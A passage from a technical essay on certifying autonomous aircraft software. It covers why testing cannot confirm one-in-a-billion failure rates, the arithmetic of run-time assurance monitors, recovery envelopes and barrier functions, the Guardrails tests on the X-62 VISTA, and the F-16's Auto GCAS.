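Debugging does not shorten the wait enough. Programmers can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one fault was removed and on less than 0.1 per cent after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing finds the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

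Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide, but this helps less if the versions fail on the same inputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence predicted. Some inputs are difficult, and different programmers get them wrong. Butler and Finelli add that an experiment can show that unreliable programs don't fail independently, but can't show that extremely reliable ones do, because shared failures would be too rare to observe.

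Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely a program that has not yet failed is to keep running without failure. They considered an observer who at first regards every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density the observer assigns to a failure rate r is proportional to e^(−rt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over this distribution gives t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion.

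Littlewood and Strigini admit that assuming such an ignorant observer is unrealistic. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their examples, the person already had to give it a 46 to 50 per cent chance, so the test added almost nothing to their confidence.

### What has stood in for statistics

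Neither paper is about autonomous aircraft or machine learning. The limit applies equally to the conventional flight-control software on today's airliners, which the authorities approved on other grounds. DO-178 sets no numerical requirement for error rates. Its drafters acknowledged that they knew of no method for estimating those rates with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's harsh summary of this position was that aviation demands a very low failure rate and, since nobody can prove it, accepts other, insufficient evidence.

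That evidence consists mainly of a careful process, simple designs, analysis and a record of safe service. Process is the hardest of these to quantify. If a development method has produced ten systems that all met the target, and that is all we know about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11/12 chance that the eleventh will also meet it. That is well short of near-certainty, and developers can rarely show that the first ten met the target.

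Simplicity and analysis are stronger evidence, because together they can support a belief that a program contains no dangerous fault. *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) distinguishes the probability that a program has no such fault, called its "probability of perfection", from its failure rate. Reviewers who have proved every property of a 300-line monitor may reasonably think it is probably faultless, and flight testing could not give them the same confidence as quickly. But the proof may rest on a mistaken requirement or assumption.

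According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), investigators have not attributed any recorded crash of a commercial aircraft to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. This record is reassuring, but it would leave out accidents like the one at Warsaw, where the software correctly implemented a flawed requirement. It is also of little use in assessing a new kind of software, because an authority must decide before the service history exists.

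Measuring software reliability still has some support. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

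### Why decisions in flight are harder to test

Flight hours rarely test an emergency function. If the cargo aircraft's engine fails once in 100,000 hours, a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year will have about 30 engine failures. To keep fatal choices of landing site below one per billion flight hours, the planner must make a fatal choice in no more than one emergency in 10,000. Under the 3/n rule, showing this would take 30,000 emergencies without a fatal choice, which at 30 a year is again 1,000 years. Those emergencies would also have to include the right mix of weather, terrain, traffic and damage.

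For statistical purposes, each emergency descent is one test, however many decisions the planner makes during it. A planner that reconsiders once a second makes 480 decisions during an eight-minute descent, so 63 emergencies would yield over 30,000 decisions but only 63 tests, because the decisions within one descent aren't independent. Each one changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next, and if the planner has misread the wind, it may misread it all the way down.

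*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows how much the independence assumption matters for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. When the analysis allowed for some doubt about independence, the confidence that an assessor could justify rose at first as failure-free decisions accumulated, but then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that the conditions stayed easy.

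The test record also applies to only one version of the software in one set of conditions. Rivera and Dietrich report in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* (2020) that developers of learned systems generally intend to "freeze" a version and test it relentlessly. But Littlewood and Strigini note that reliability varies considerably from one user's environment to another, and that engineers have no accepted way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Test flights may also be easier than normal service, because crews tend to avoid bad weather and crowded areas until they trust the aircraft, and a planner is most likely to go wrong in those conditions.

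### Simulation and importance sampling

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their conclusion. Engineers can measure even a very low failure rate if a system rarely receives input and can be tested much faster than real time. A system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The emergency planner is such a system. Simulating 30,000 eight-minute descents in real time takes 4,000 hours on one computer, or 40 hours on 100 computers.

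The difficulty is then to show that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. Suppose that one real emergency in 1,000 involves something missing from the simulator, such as a field under plastic sheeting, and that the planner might fail whenever this happens. Even a billion successful simulations could not then support a claimed failure rate below about one in 1,000 emergencies, which is ten times the target. Testing also requires a way to judge whether each simulated landing was acceptable, and more runs won't correct errors in that judgment. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the shortage of tests, but that doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results now limited what engineers could claim.

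Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give those results less weight to compensate. Suppose strong headwinds occur in one emergency in 1,000, but engineers include them in 500 of 1,000 simulated emergencies. Each of those 500 runs then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. If the planner fails in 50 of them and in no other runs, the weighted total is 50/500, or 0.1 failures in 1,000 runs, so the estimated failure probability is one in 10,000. A thousand ordinary random runs would probably have produced no failures.

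The weights are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If strong headwinds are three times as common as assumed, the true failure probability is three times the estimate. The method can also miss a cause of failure that nobody thought to sample more often.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied importance sampling to a neural network that detects runways. Their program tests the network on a few simulated images, then builds a quick statistical approximation of where the network fails and uses it to choose the next images. It favours images where the approximation is least certain, those on the border between success and failure, and those most likely to cause failures in service. They reported more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer tests, and said the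 work was supplementing the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. But they varied only the approach angle and the distance to the runway, so the estimated failure probability does not account for rain or worn runway markings.

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) observe in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that importance sampling and methods that use real trials to correct a simulator's bias both work best when the simulator closely matches reality. They conclude that estimates of real performance have not improved in proportion to the abundance of simulated data. Their own method still needs real trials, and it uses many deliberately varied simulators to decide how much weight each trial should have.

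### Starting from earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them include that knowledge as evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies these methods to self-driving cars. The safety claim is that these cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused about one per 92 million miles. Without prior evidence, supporting this claim with 95 per cent confidence takes 275 million miles of driving without a death.

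Suppose an assessor is already 90 per cent confident, from design evidence and simulation, that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method used by Zhao and colleagues assumes the worst about the remaining 10 per cent, which is that the car's true rate is just above the acceptable limit. Raising confidence that the car is within the limit to 95 per cent then takes 69 million miles of testing. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles, which is more than one who states no prior belief would need.

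This reduces the testing needed, but not by enough for aviation. An assessor who starts with the same 90 per cent confidence that an aircraft is a hundred times better than its target of one failure in a billion hours would still need about 755 million failure-free hours. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would take 250 years to fly them, instead of 1,000 years. To finish within a decade, the assessor would have to start with almost 95 per cent confidence, which is what the test was meant to establish.

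Moving to new conditions reduces the saving. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had completed its 69 million miles in one city and then moved to another. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs about 19 million more miles there, compared with about 170 million if the assessor is 80 per cent sure.

After a failure, the assessment depends more on how well the developers kept their records. A monitor can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. In one of Salako and Muhammad's calculations, a monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who distinguished the two kinds of error needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who didn't. With weaker prior evidence, no number of further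 correct decisions was enough. A single error counts heavily against the monitor if that kind of error was supposed to be almost impossible.

### The arithmetic of a monitor

Run-time assurance appears to avoid the problem by replacing a claim that is impossible to test with two modest ones. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flight hours, and the protection (the monitor, switch and recovery function) fails once in every 100,000 times it has to act. If the two failures are independent, multiplying the figures gives one unprotected error in a billion hours.

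Now suppose that 1 per cent of the planner's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, such as a false height reading that both use. If the planner makes one error in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors, the result is one accident in a million hours, which is a thousand times worse. Making the monitor more reliable in other circumstances would hardly help, because the rate would still be one in a million even if the monitor never otherwise failed.

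| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The planner errs at most once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 flight hours | One year with 10 aircraft |
| The protection fails at most once in 100,000 staged demands | 300,000 staged demands | 5,000 computer hours at one minute each |
| At most 1 per cent of planner errors get past the protection | 300 real planner errors | About one year with 1,000 aircraft |
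| At most one planner error in 100,000 gets past the protection | 300,000 real planner errors | About 1,000 years with 1,000 aircraft |

Engineers can feasibly establish each of the two modest claims, but together these don't establish the one-in-a-billion claim. Feeding the monitor a dangerous command tests whether it reacts to danger. It doesn't reproduce whatever would have caused the planner to make that error in service, so engineers can't tell whether the same cause would also have disabled the monitor. They can only learn that from real errors or very faithful copies of them.

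A long test can give false reassurance that versions of a program fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test has about a 92 per cent chance of showing no shared failure. Engineers could then assume independence and overstate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

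The monitor is still worth having. Neogi and colleagues propose judging a protective measure by how much it reduces the risk from a particular hazard, and the monitor reduces it a hundredfold even if 1 per cent of errors are shared. But one failure in 100,000 demands is an ambitious figure. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for British nuclear power stations that allowed no claim better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

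### What would settle the dispute

Nobody seriously disputes the arithmetic, but people disagree about whether process, simplicity and proof can justify confidence that testing cannot. Littlewood and Strigini describe some engineers who regard any failure probability for software as self-delusion, and others who defend DO-178 on the grounds that a one-in-a-billion failure probability is impossible to measure. They reply that both groups are predicting how often approved systems will cause accidents, and that evidence could show which practices work better. In 2011 they complained that the industry wasn't collecting such evidence, for example by recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

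For autonomous aircraft, the most useful record would be of real planner errors and the monitor's response to each. Developers could start collecting it by running the planner and monitor in shadow operations on crewed flights. At one error in 10,000 hours, a year on 1,000 aircraft would produce about 300 errors. Catching all of them would directly support the claim of one accident in a million hours. If the monitor missed a few, engineers would learn which failures it and the planner had in common. They would also need to compare simulated flights with real ones to learn how far they can trust the simulator in conditions that nobody has flown.

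No such test programme could confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli saw only two options and found neither appealing. An authority could lower the required reliability to a level that testing can confirm, or it could stop expecting experiments to confirm it. The first is reasonable for a cargo aircraft over farmland, where an authority might accept one accident in a million hours, although Littlewood and Strigini rightly call this a social and political decision about acceptable risk. For a passenger aircraft, an authority would have to rely on the second. That is easier to defend for a monitor simple enough to prove correct than for a learned planner, and it still requires a convincing argument that no common cause can make both the monitor and the planner fail.

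## Whether a safe way out always exists

Even a monitor that never fails cannot save an aircraft once recovery is no longer possible. On 4 April 2018 a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, stopped moving the controls at the start of a steep dive over Nevada. According to the Air Force accident report, no safe recovery was possible at that dive angle below 2,300 feet (about 700 metres) above the ground. The aircraft, which was working normally, passed that height roughly two seconds after the pilot's last deliberate input. About three seconds later, at 406 feet, the pilot pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft hit the ground a second later and the pilot died.

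### How much height a recovery uses

If an aircraft is sinking at 50 metres per second towards an altitude floor, and its RTA system needs one second to detect the danger and start the recovery, the aircraft loses 50 metres in that second. It then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 2 g, or 19.6 metres per second squared. The wings have to produce 3 g, because 1 g only balances the weight. Stopping the descent takes about two and a half seconds and another 64 metres. The system must therefore begin to respond at least 114 metres above the floor.

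If v is the sink rate, d the delay and a the net upward acceleration, the height lost is vd + v²/2a. At a sink rate of 50 metres per second, increasing the delay from one second to two raises the height lost from 114 to 164 metres. Doubling the sink rate to 100 metres per second, with a one-second delay, raises it to 355 metres, because the second term grows with the square of the sink rate. With the same one-second delay, an aircraft sinking at 50 metres per second from 100 metres above its altitude floor is still above the floor but can no longer avoid going below it.

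The strength of the pull-up matters as much as the delay. In December 2020 an F-16 pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and crashed in Michigan. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) examined one moment in the descent, when the aircraft was diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots. An immediate 7 g pull with the wings level would have recovered it in about 2,000 feet. At 4 g, the most that investigators think the pilot pulled, the recovery would have taken 3,500 to 4,000 feet. If the aircraft were in that dive 3,000 feet above the ground, it could recover at 7 g but not at 4 g. Engineers therefore cannot say whether a state is safe until they have chosen the recovery manoeuvre.

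### Finding the envelope by simulating the recovery

A set of states is forward invariant under a control rule if an aircraft that starts in the set and follows the rule never leaves it. The safety envelope has to be forward invariant under the recovery function. The set of all states that satisfy the limits at one moment is usually not forward invariant.

The whole envelope of a real aircraft is difficult to describe in advance. An RTA system can instead start from a backup set, a small set of states in which the recovery function can obviously keep the aircraft safe, such as level flight above the floor. During the flight, the system repeatedly simulates the recovery to check that the aircraft could reach the backup set without breaking a limit.

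| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The aircraft's present state, such as its height, speed and attitude |
| r(x) | The recovery function's command in state x |
| h(x) | The margin to the nearest limit, which is negative if the aircraft has broken one |
| b(x) | The margin inside the backup set, which is negative outside it |
| T | How many seconds ahead the system simulates |
| p(t, x) | The predicted state after t seconds of recovery from x |
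| m(x) | The overall safety margin |

The overall margin is the worst value found in the simulation:

m(x) = the smaller of b(p(T, x)) and the lowest value of h(p(t, x)) for t between 0 and T.

The envelope S consists of every state for which m(x) is zero or more. From any such state, the recovery keeps the aircraft within its limits for T seconds and brings it into the backup set, where it can stay. At each point along the way, the aircraft can complete the rest of the recovery, so it remains in S. S is therefore forward invariant under the recovery function.

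In the altitude example, m is the aircraft's lowest simulated height above the floor, as long as the simulation ends comfortably in level flight or a climb. An aircraft at 150 metres, sinking at 50 metres per second, has a margin of 150 − 114 = 36 metres.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, combined this calculation with a gradual handover of control in a system called Guardrails. The aircraft receives the command

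u = (1 − λ)u_d + λr(x),

where u_d is the command that the pilot or planner wants and λ is the recovery function's share of control. The share is λ = e^(−βm) when m is positive, and 1 when m is zero or less. Designers choose the positive number β, which sets how close to the edge the system waits before it acts. With β at 0.05 per metre, the recovery function has less than 1 per cent of the control when the margin is 100 metres, 17 per cent at 36 metres and 61 per cent at 10 metres. At the edge it has full control, which is why the aircraft cannot leave the envelope.

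That guarantee applies to the mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real aircraft behaves very differently. One remedy is to model a range of possible behaviour and plan for the worst case. If the delay could be from one to two seconds, the system has to allow 164 metres every time, even though most recoveries will need less.

### Reachability analysis and barrier functions

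Reachability analysis looks for every state from which at least one manoeuvre would work, whereas simulating a single recovery finds only the states from which that manoeuvre works. The analysis starts from the states that break a limit and calculates backwards to find those from which no permitted command could prevent a violation. The remaining states, known as the viability kernel, form the largest safe envelope the model allows. The calculation can also assume that gusts or other disturbances always push the aircraft the wrong way.

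The computation needed rises exponentially with the number of quantities in the model. A simple model of wings-level flight needs three: height, pitch angle and g. If engineers divide each into 50 values, they have 125,000 states to examine. The model that Singletary and colleagues used for turning flight has eight quantities, which would give 39 trillion states with the same division.

Control barrier functions need much less computation because they solve only a small optimisation problem on each cycle. The earlier rule that kept a drone's closing speed below a tenth of its distance from a fence is an example. In general, such a rule requires h′ ≥ −αh, where h′ is the rate at which the margin h changes and α is a positive number.

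The guarantee is as strong as with reachability analysis, but only if the aircraft always has a command it can carry out that satisfies the rule. Designers can easily get this wrong. Suppose the rule limits the drone's approach speed to half its remaining distance from the fence per second, instead of a tenth. At 16 metres, the drone may approach at 8 metres per second, but keeping to the limit would then require braking at 4 metres per second squared, twice what the drone can manage.

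Basing the barrier function on a simulated recovery avoids this error, because the simulation uses only commands the aircraft can carry out. The usual form of that method also requires calculating how a small change in each quantity would alter the simulated path, which means tracking 64 extra numbers for eight quantities. Guardrails avoids this calculation by blending the commands instead of optimising them.

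| | Reachability analysis | Barrier function with optimisation | Simulated recovery with blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before flight | Very large calculation over all states | Finding a valid function | Choosing a recovery and a backup set |
| Work in flight | Looking up the result | Small optimisation on each cycle | One simulation on each cycle |
| Envelope | The largest the model allows | Depends on the function | States from which the chosen recovery works |
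| Main weakness | Impractical for detailed models | A permitted command may not exist | May intervene when another manoeuvre would still work |

Simulating a recovery is the most practical of the three methods for a whole aircraft. Reachability analysis is still useful on a simplified model, where it can show how much of the possible envelope is lost by relying on the chosen manoeuvre.

### Guardrails on a modified F-16

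Singletary and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California to test Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to try out new flight-control software. They completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. As far as the researchers know, the results, published in March 2026, are the first from a full-size fixed-wing aircraft using control based on barrier functions. Singletary runs a company that develops safety systems of this kind.

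In the tests, the aircraft had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and on one side of an invisible boundary, or geofence. A human pilot gave the commands throughout and tried to break these limits. In one test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break a combination of them for ten minutes.

Guardrails' recovery manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. The turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, an aircraft heading straight for the geofence needs about 2.4 kilometres to turn parallel to it, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. At 75 degrees it needs only 1.1 kilometres, but the turn takes 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. In one of the combined tests, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees and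 held it parallel to the geofence while the pilot tried to turn towards it.

The aircraft stayed within its altitude and geofence limits. In the altitude test, the pilot kept some control even at the floor and ceiling. But the measured g exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because Guardrails capped only the g it commanded and was designed as if the aircraft would respond in a simple way. A margin inside the limit would have prevented these overshoots. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the floor. Giving the recovery function more control would have reduced this motion, but the researchers chose to preserve the pilot's authority.

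The model simplified the aircraft to a point whose nose always pointed where it was going. It left out wind and changes in airspeed, although the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. A turn at 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank takes about 18 seconds to bring the aircraft parallel to the geofence. In that time, a 30-metre-per-second wind blowing towards the geofence would carry the aircraft about 550 metres further than the model predicted.

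These simplifications matter more than the use of human pilots. The mathematics is the same for a pilot's commands and a planner's, and the test pilots tried harder to break the limits than a sensible planner would. But a floor at 18,700 feet is safe to test because a small mistake there hurts nobody, whereas near the ground a drone maker would have to measure the model's errors and add a margin large enough to cover them.

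### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best evidence from regular service comes from Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It detects an imminent crash by comparing the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map, then pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

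The developers ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing collisions. Under the rules described in Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. It must also leave pilots free to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation. These rules are why it acts so late. A warning has to come early enough for a pilot to react, so it will often sound when a pilot is flying low on purpose, whereas an automatic recovery can start later.

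Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups had been a random sample of real emergencies, we could be 95 per cent confident that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560. It entered service in 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports similar plans for two American naval aircraft.

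The system's failures are harder to assess because the published totals include only successes, and leave out any crash it should have prevented and any unnecessary pull-up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that when military testers met an allied pilot whom the system had saved, the testers were still working on fixes for problems found in service.

Auto GCAS also covers only one kind of accident, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, these accidents account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26 per cent of aircraft losses. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those deaths. If so, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths, but about three-quarters of aircraft losses have other causes.

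The aircraft that crashed in Michigan in 2020 did not have Auto GCAS. It had an older warning function that calculated the height needed for a 4 g pull-up, but the function relied on a radar altimeter that could not measure height in such a steep dive. Investigators concluded that it would not have warned the pilot.

### When there may be no recovery

If an aircraft's engine fails over a city, a pull-up does little, because without power the aircraft can gain height only by losing speed. The Wisconsin National Guard's *Engine Failure Cause of June F-16 Fighter Crash* describes an F-16 that hit an unoccupied holiday home after its engine failed. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) describes another F-16 that came down near homes in September 2026, after radio traffic indicated a possible bird strike. Both crashes show how little control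 a pilot may have over where a disabled aircraft lands.

The monitor has to deal with this hazard before the engine fails. A single-engined drone that glides 12 metres for every metre of height can cover 7.2 kilometres from 600 metres. From the centre of a city 20 kilometres wide, it would need to glide 10 kilometres to reach the edge, which takes at least 833 metres of height, plus a margin for wind and turning. The monitor should therefore treat engine failure as possible at any moment and keep the planner from routing the drone over the centre below that height. American rules already require pilots to fly high enough to land without undue danger to people below if an engine fails, except during take-off and landing.

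The exception is necessary because an aircraft leaving a city airport has to pass through states with no good landing site. If it spends one minute of each flight in those states, and its engine fails once in 100,000 hours, the engine will fail during that minute about once in 6 million flights. No recovery function can remove that risk, but an authority can decide whether it is acceptable.

A simple altitude floor would prevent every landing, so on final approach the monitor has to permit a descent towards the runway. The recovery is a go-around, in which the aircraft stops descending and climbs away. If the aircraft is sinking at 3.5 metres per second, takes three seconds to respond and then accelerates upwards at a net 0.1 g, it will lose about 17 metres before it starts to climb. If it begins the go-around below that height, its wheels may touch the runway, which is usually acceptable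 if the aircraft is properly lined up.

After touchdown, an aircraft may no longer have a safe way out. An aircraft travelling at 60 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 600 metres to stop. If it has only 500 metres of runway left, and that is too short to take off again, it will run off the end. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on another 2018 crash describes an F-16 that ran off the end of a runway at Lake Havasu City, Arizona, during an emergency landing. The pilot ejected safely, but the crash destroyed the aircraft. A recovery function that lands the aircraft must therefore check the stopping distance while the aircraft can still climb away.

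An aircraft can circle safely only while its fuel lasts. The backup set in Guardrails consists of states in which the aircraft has completed its turn, which was adequate for a ten-minute test but is not safe indefinitely. Strictly speaking, the backup set for a whole flight has to consist of states in which the aircraft is stopped on the ground, and the simulation has to include the fuel needed to get there.

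If the cargo aircraft is circling with both engines working and 30 minutes of fuel left, 20 minutes from the only airport it can use, it has to leave within ten minutes. If it leaves at the last moment and the runway closes on the way, it has nowhere else to land. The monitor could require two reachable airports until the aircraft is close to landing. Airlines carry fuel for a second airport, plus a reserve, for similar reasons. The rule would end some flights early that would have landed normally, but without it one blocked runway could cause a crash.

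In dense traffic, a climb that avoids the ground may lead into another aircraft. An integrated collision-avoidance system, such as the US Air Force's described in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), can reject a recovery that avoids one hazard but creates the other. It still has to predict what the other pilots will do.

Predictions of another aircraft's position quickly become uncertain. An aircraft that can accelerate sideways at half a g could be about 250 metres to either side of its expected path after 10 seconds, and nearly a kilometre after 20. In crowded airspace, a monitor that allows for every path the other aircraft could take may find no recovery manoeuvre that is sure to be safe, even when no aircraft are on course to collide. TCAS reduces the uncertainty by coordinating between aircraft, so that one climbs while the other descends. Without coordination, the practical remedy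 is to keep aircraft further apart, which limits how many can use the airspace.

Safety limits can conflict. The 4 g limit in the VISTA tests would have been dangerous in the Michigan dive. At 3,000 feet above the ground, the aircraft could have avoided a crash only by pulling more than 4 g. A system that treated both the 4 g limit and avoiding the ground as absolute would have found no recovery.

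The formula for m(x) doesn't resolve this, because it takes the smallest margin regardless of which violation would do more harm. The decision about which limit to break should not depend on how a programmer chose to scale metres against g. Designers can instead calculate one envelope with every limit in force and a larger one without the limits they are prepared to break. Crossing a boundary into airspace full of passenger aircraft is much harder to justify than exceeding a comfort limit to avoid the ground.

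Outside the largest envelope, the safety proof gives no reason to prefer the recovery function to the planner. Pulling up as hard as possible is still sensible in a dive, since it reduces the impact speed and the aircraft may recover if the model underestimated its ability to do so. But after an engine failure over a city, a fixed glide towards an unreachable airstrip could be worse than the planner's choice of a river or an empty car park. Designers need a separate emergency function to limit harm, and its safety case will involve the judgement about people and places that RTA was supposed to avoid.

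### Wide margins and needless interventions

Extra margin protects against prediction errors, but it also makes the system intervene when the aircraft is in no danger. In the altitude example, suppose the height lost in a recovery is normally distributed, with a mean of 114 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres. If recoveries start 20 metres early, about one in 44 will go below the floor. Starting 30 metres early reduces that to one in 740, and 40 metres to about one in 32,000. Extreme errors are likely to be more common in practice than under a normal distribution, so designers should not rely on the last figure.

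If pilots can turn the system off, a wider margin may lead to more deaths than it prevents, because it causes more needless interventions. Increasing the margin from 20 to 30 metres prevents a violation in about 2 per cent of recoveries. If the extra interventions annoy pilots into turning the system off on more than about 2 per cent of flights, the change makes flying more dangerous, assuming that emergencies are equally likely on every flight. The developers of Auto GCAS were therefore right to put avoiding interference ahead of preventing every possible collision.

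A pilotless cargo aircraft can usually use wider margins than a fighter, because it has no pilot on board to be annoyed by unnecessary manoeuvres and no need to fly low over terrain. In cruise, an unnecessary turn may add only a few minutes to the flight. Near a runway or other traffic, though, each unnecessary manoeuvre creates a new risk, so margins should vary with the phase of flight.

The same problem arises in Guardrails with the choice of β. Singletary and colleagues found that the system began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. A larger β would delay the intervention, but would make the handover more abrupt and could worsen the bobbing. They suggest that a better recovery manoeuvre might also help, because it would enlarge the envelope.

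### Showing that a recovery function covers its hazards

The evidence should begin with a list of hazards for each phase of flight, including failures that weaken the recovery. An engine failure, a jammed control surface or a strong wind can reduce the range of states from which the aircraft can recover, just when it needs to. For each combination of hazard and flight phase, designers should identify the states from which recovery fails and calculate how long a normal flight spends in them.

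Engineers then need to examine recoveries that begin at the edge of the claimed envelope, with the aircraft at its heaviest, fastest and steepest, because a recovery that works from the middle may fail from the edge. Proof or simulation can cover large numbers of these cases, and flight tests can measure how far the real aircraft departs from the prediction. If the aircraft sometimes loses 15 metres more than predicted, a 10-metre margin is too small, however many simulations succeeded.

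Flight tests alone cannot cover every dangerous situation. The researchers chose the limits and conditions for the 14 VISTA test points, so the points were not a random sample of such situations. Even if they had been, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The tests are good evidence that the method can work on a real aircraft, but very little evidence of how often it would fail in service.

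Once the system is in service, operators should record needless interventions and missed recoveries as well as saves, along with the hours flown. Poor accident data delayed Auto GCAS. The programme had stopped in the 1990s, and when Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003, the study he had received lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. According to Airman Magazine, he obtained those hours and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot was incapacitated or reacted too slowly, not because of combat or mechanical failure. His findings helped persuade the Air Force to install the system.

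## Whether the monitor can detect danger in time and be trusted

A good recovery manoeuvre is useless if it doesn't start in time. The warning function on the F-16 that crashed in Michigan would have given no alarm, because it had no usable height reading. How far engineers can trust a monitor depends first on what it has to measure.

### What a monitor can check

In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) sorts monitors by whether they examine a learned function's inputs, its internal workings, its outputs or the state of the whole aircraft. A monitor can also check whether the flight is still within the ODD, using measurements such as height and speed.

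| What the monitor checks | Example on the cargo aircraft | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft state | Whether enough height remains to reach the airstrip | Dangers that no limit describes, such as people below |
| The function's output | Whether the chosen site has jumped several kilometres in a second | A steady, believable wrong answer |
| The function's inputs | Whether the camera image resembles the training images | A familiar-looking image that the network misjudges |
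| The ODD | Whether light, height and speed are within the stated ranges | A condition nobody listed, such as plastic sheeting |

The aircraft's state is the easiest thing to monitor because engineers can write the limit in metres or degrees, assured instruments already measure these quantities, and the monitor does not have to work out why the aircraft is in danger.

Perception is the hardest function to monitor. To check that a network correctly classified a field as clear, the monitor has to determine whether the field is clear. If a simple program that could be proven correct were able to do that from the same image, the designers would use it instead of the network. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the learned function.

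*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) distinguishes a taxiing aircraft's true position from a neural network's estimate of it. Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres left of the centreline, but the network estimates that it is exactly on the line. A monitor that receives only the estimate calculates an error of zero, and the aircraft continues 6 metres off the line. The monitor needs a second source of information about the true position, such as satellite navigation. Satellite navigation can't detect obstacles such as a cow in a field, so the cargo aircraft would need another sensor, perhaps an infrared camera.

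### Why most alarms are false

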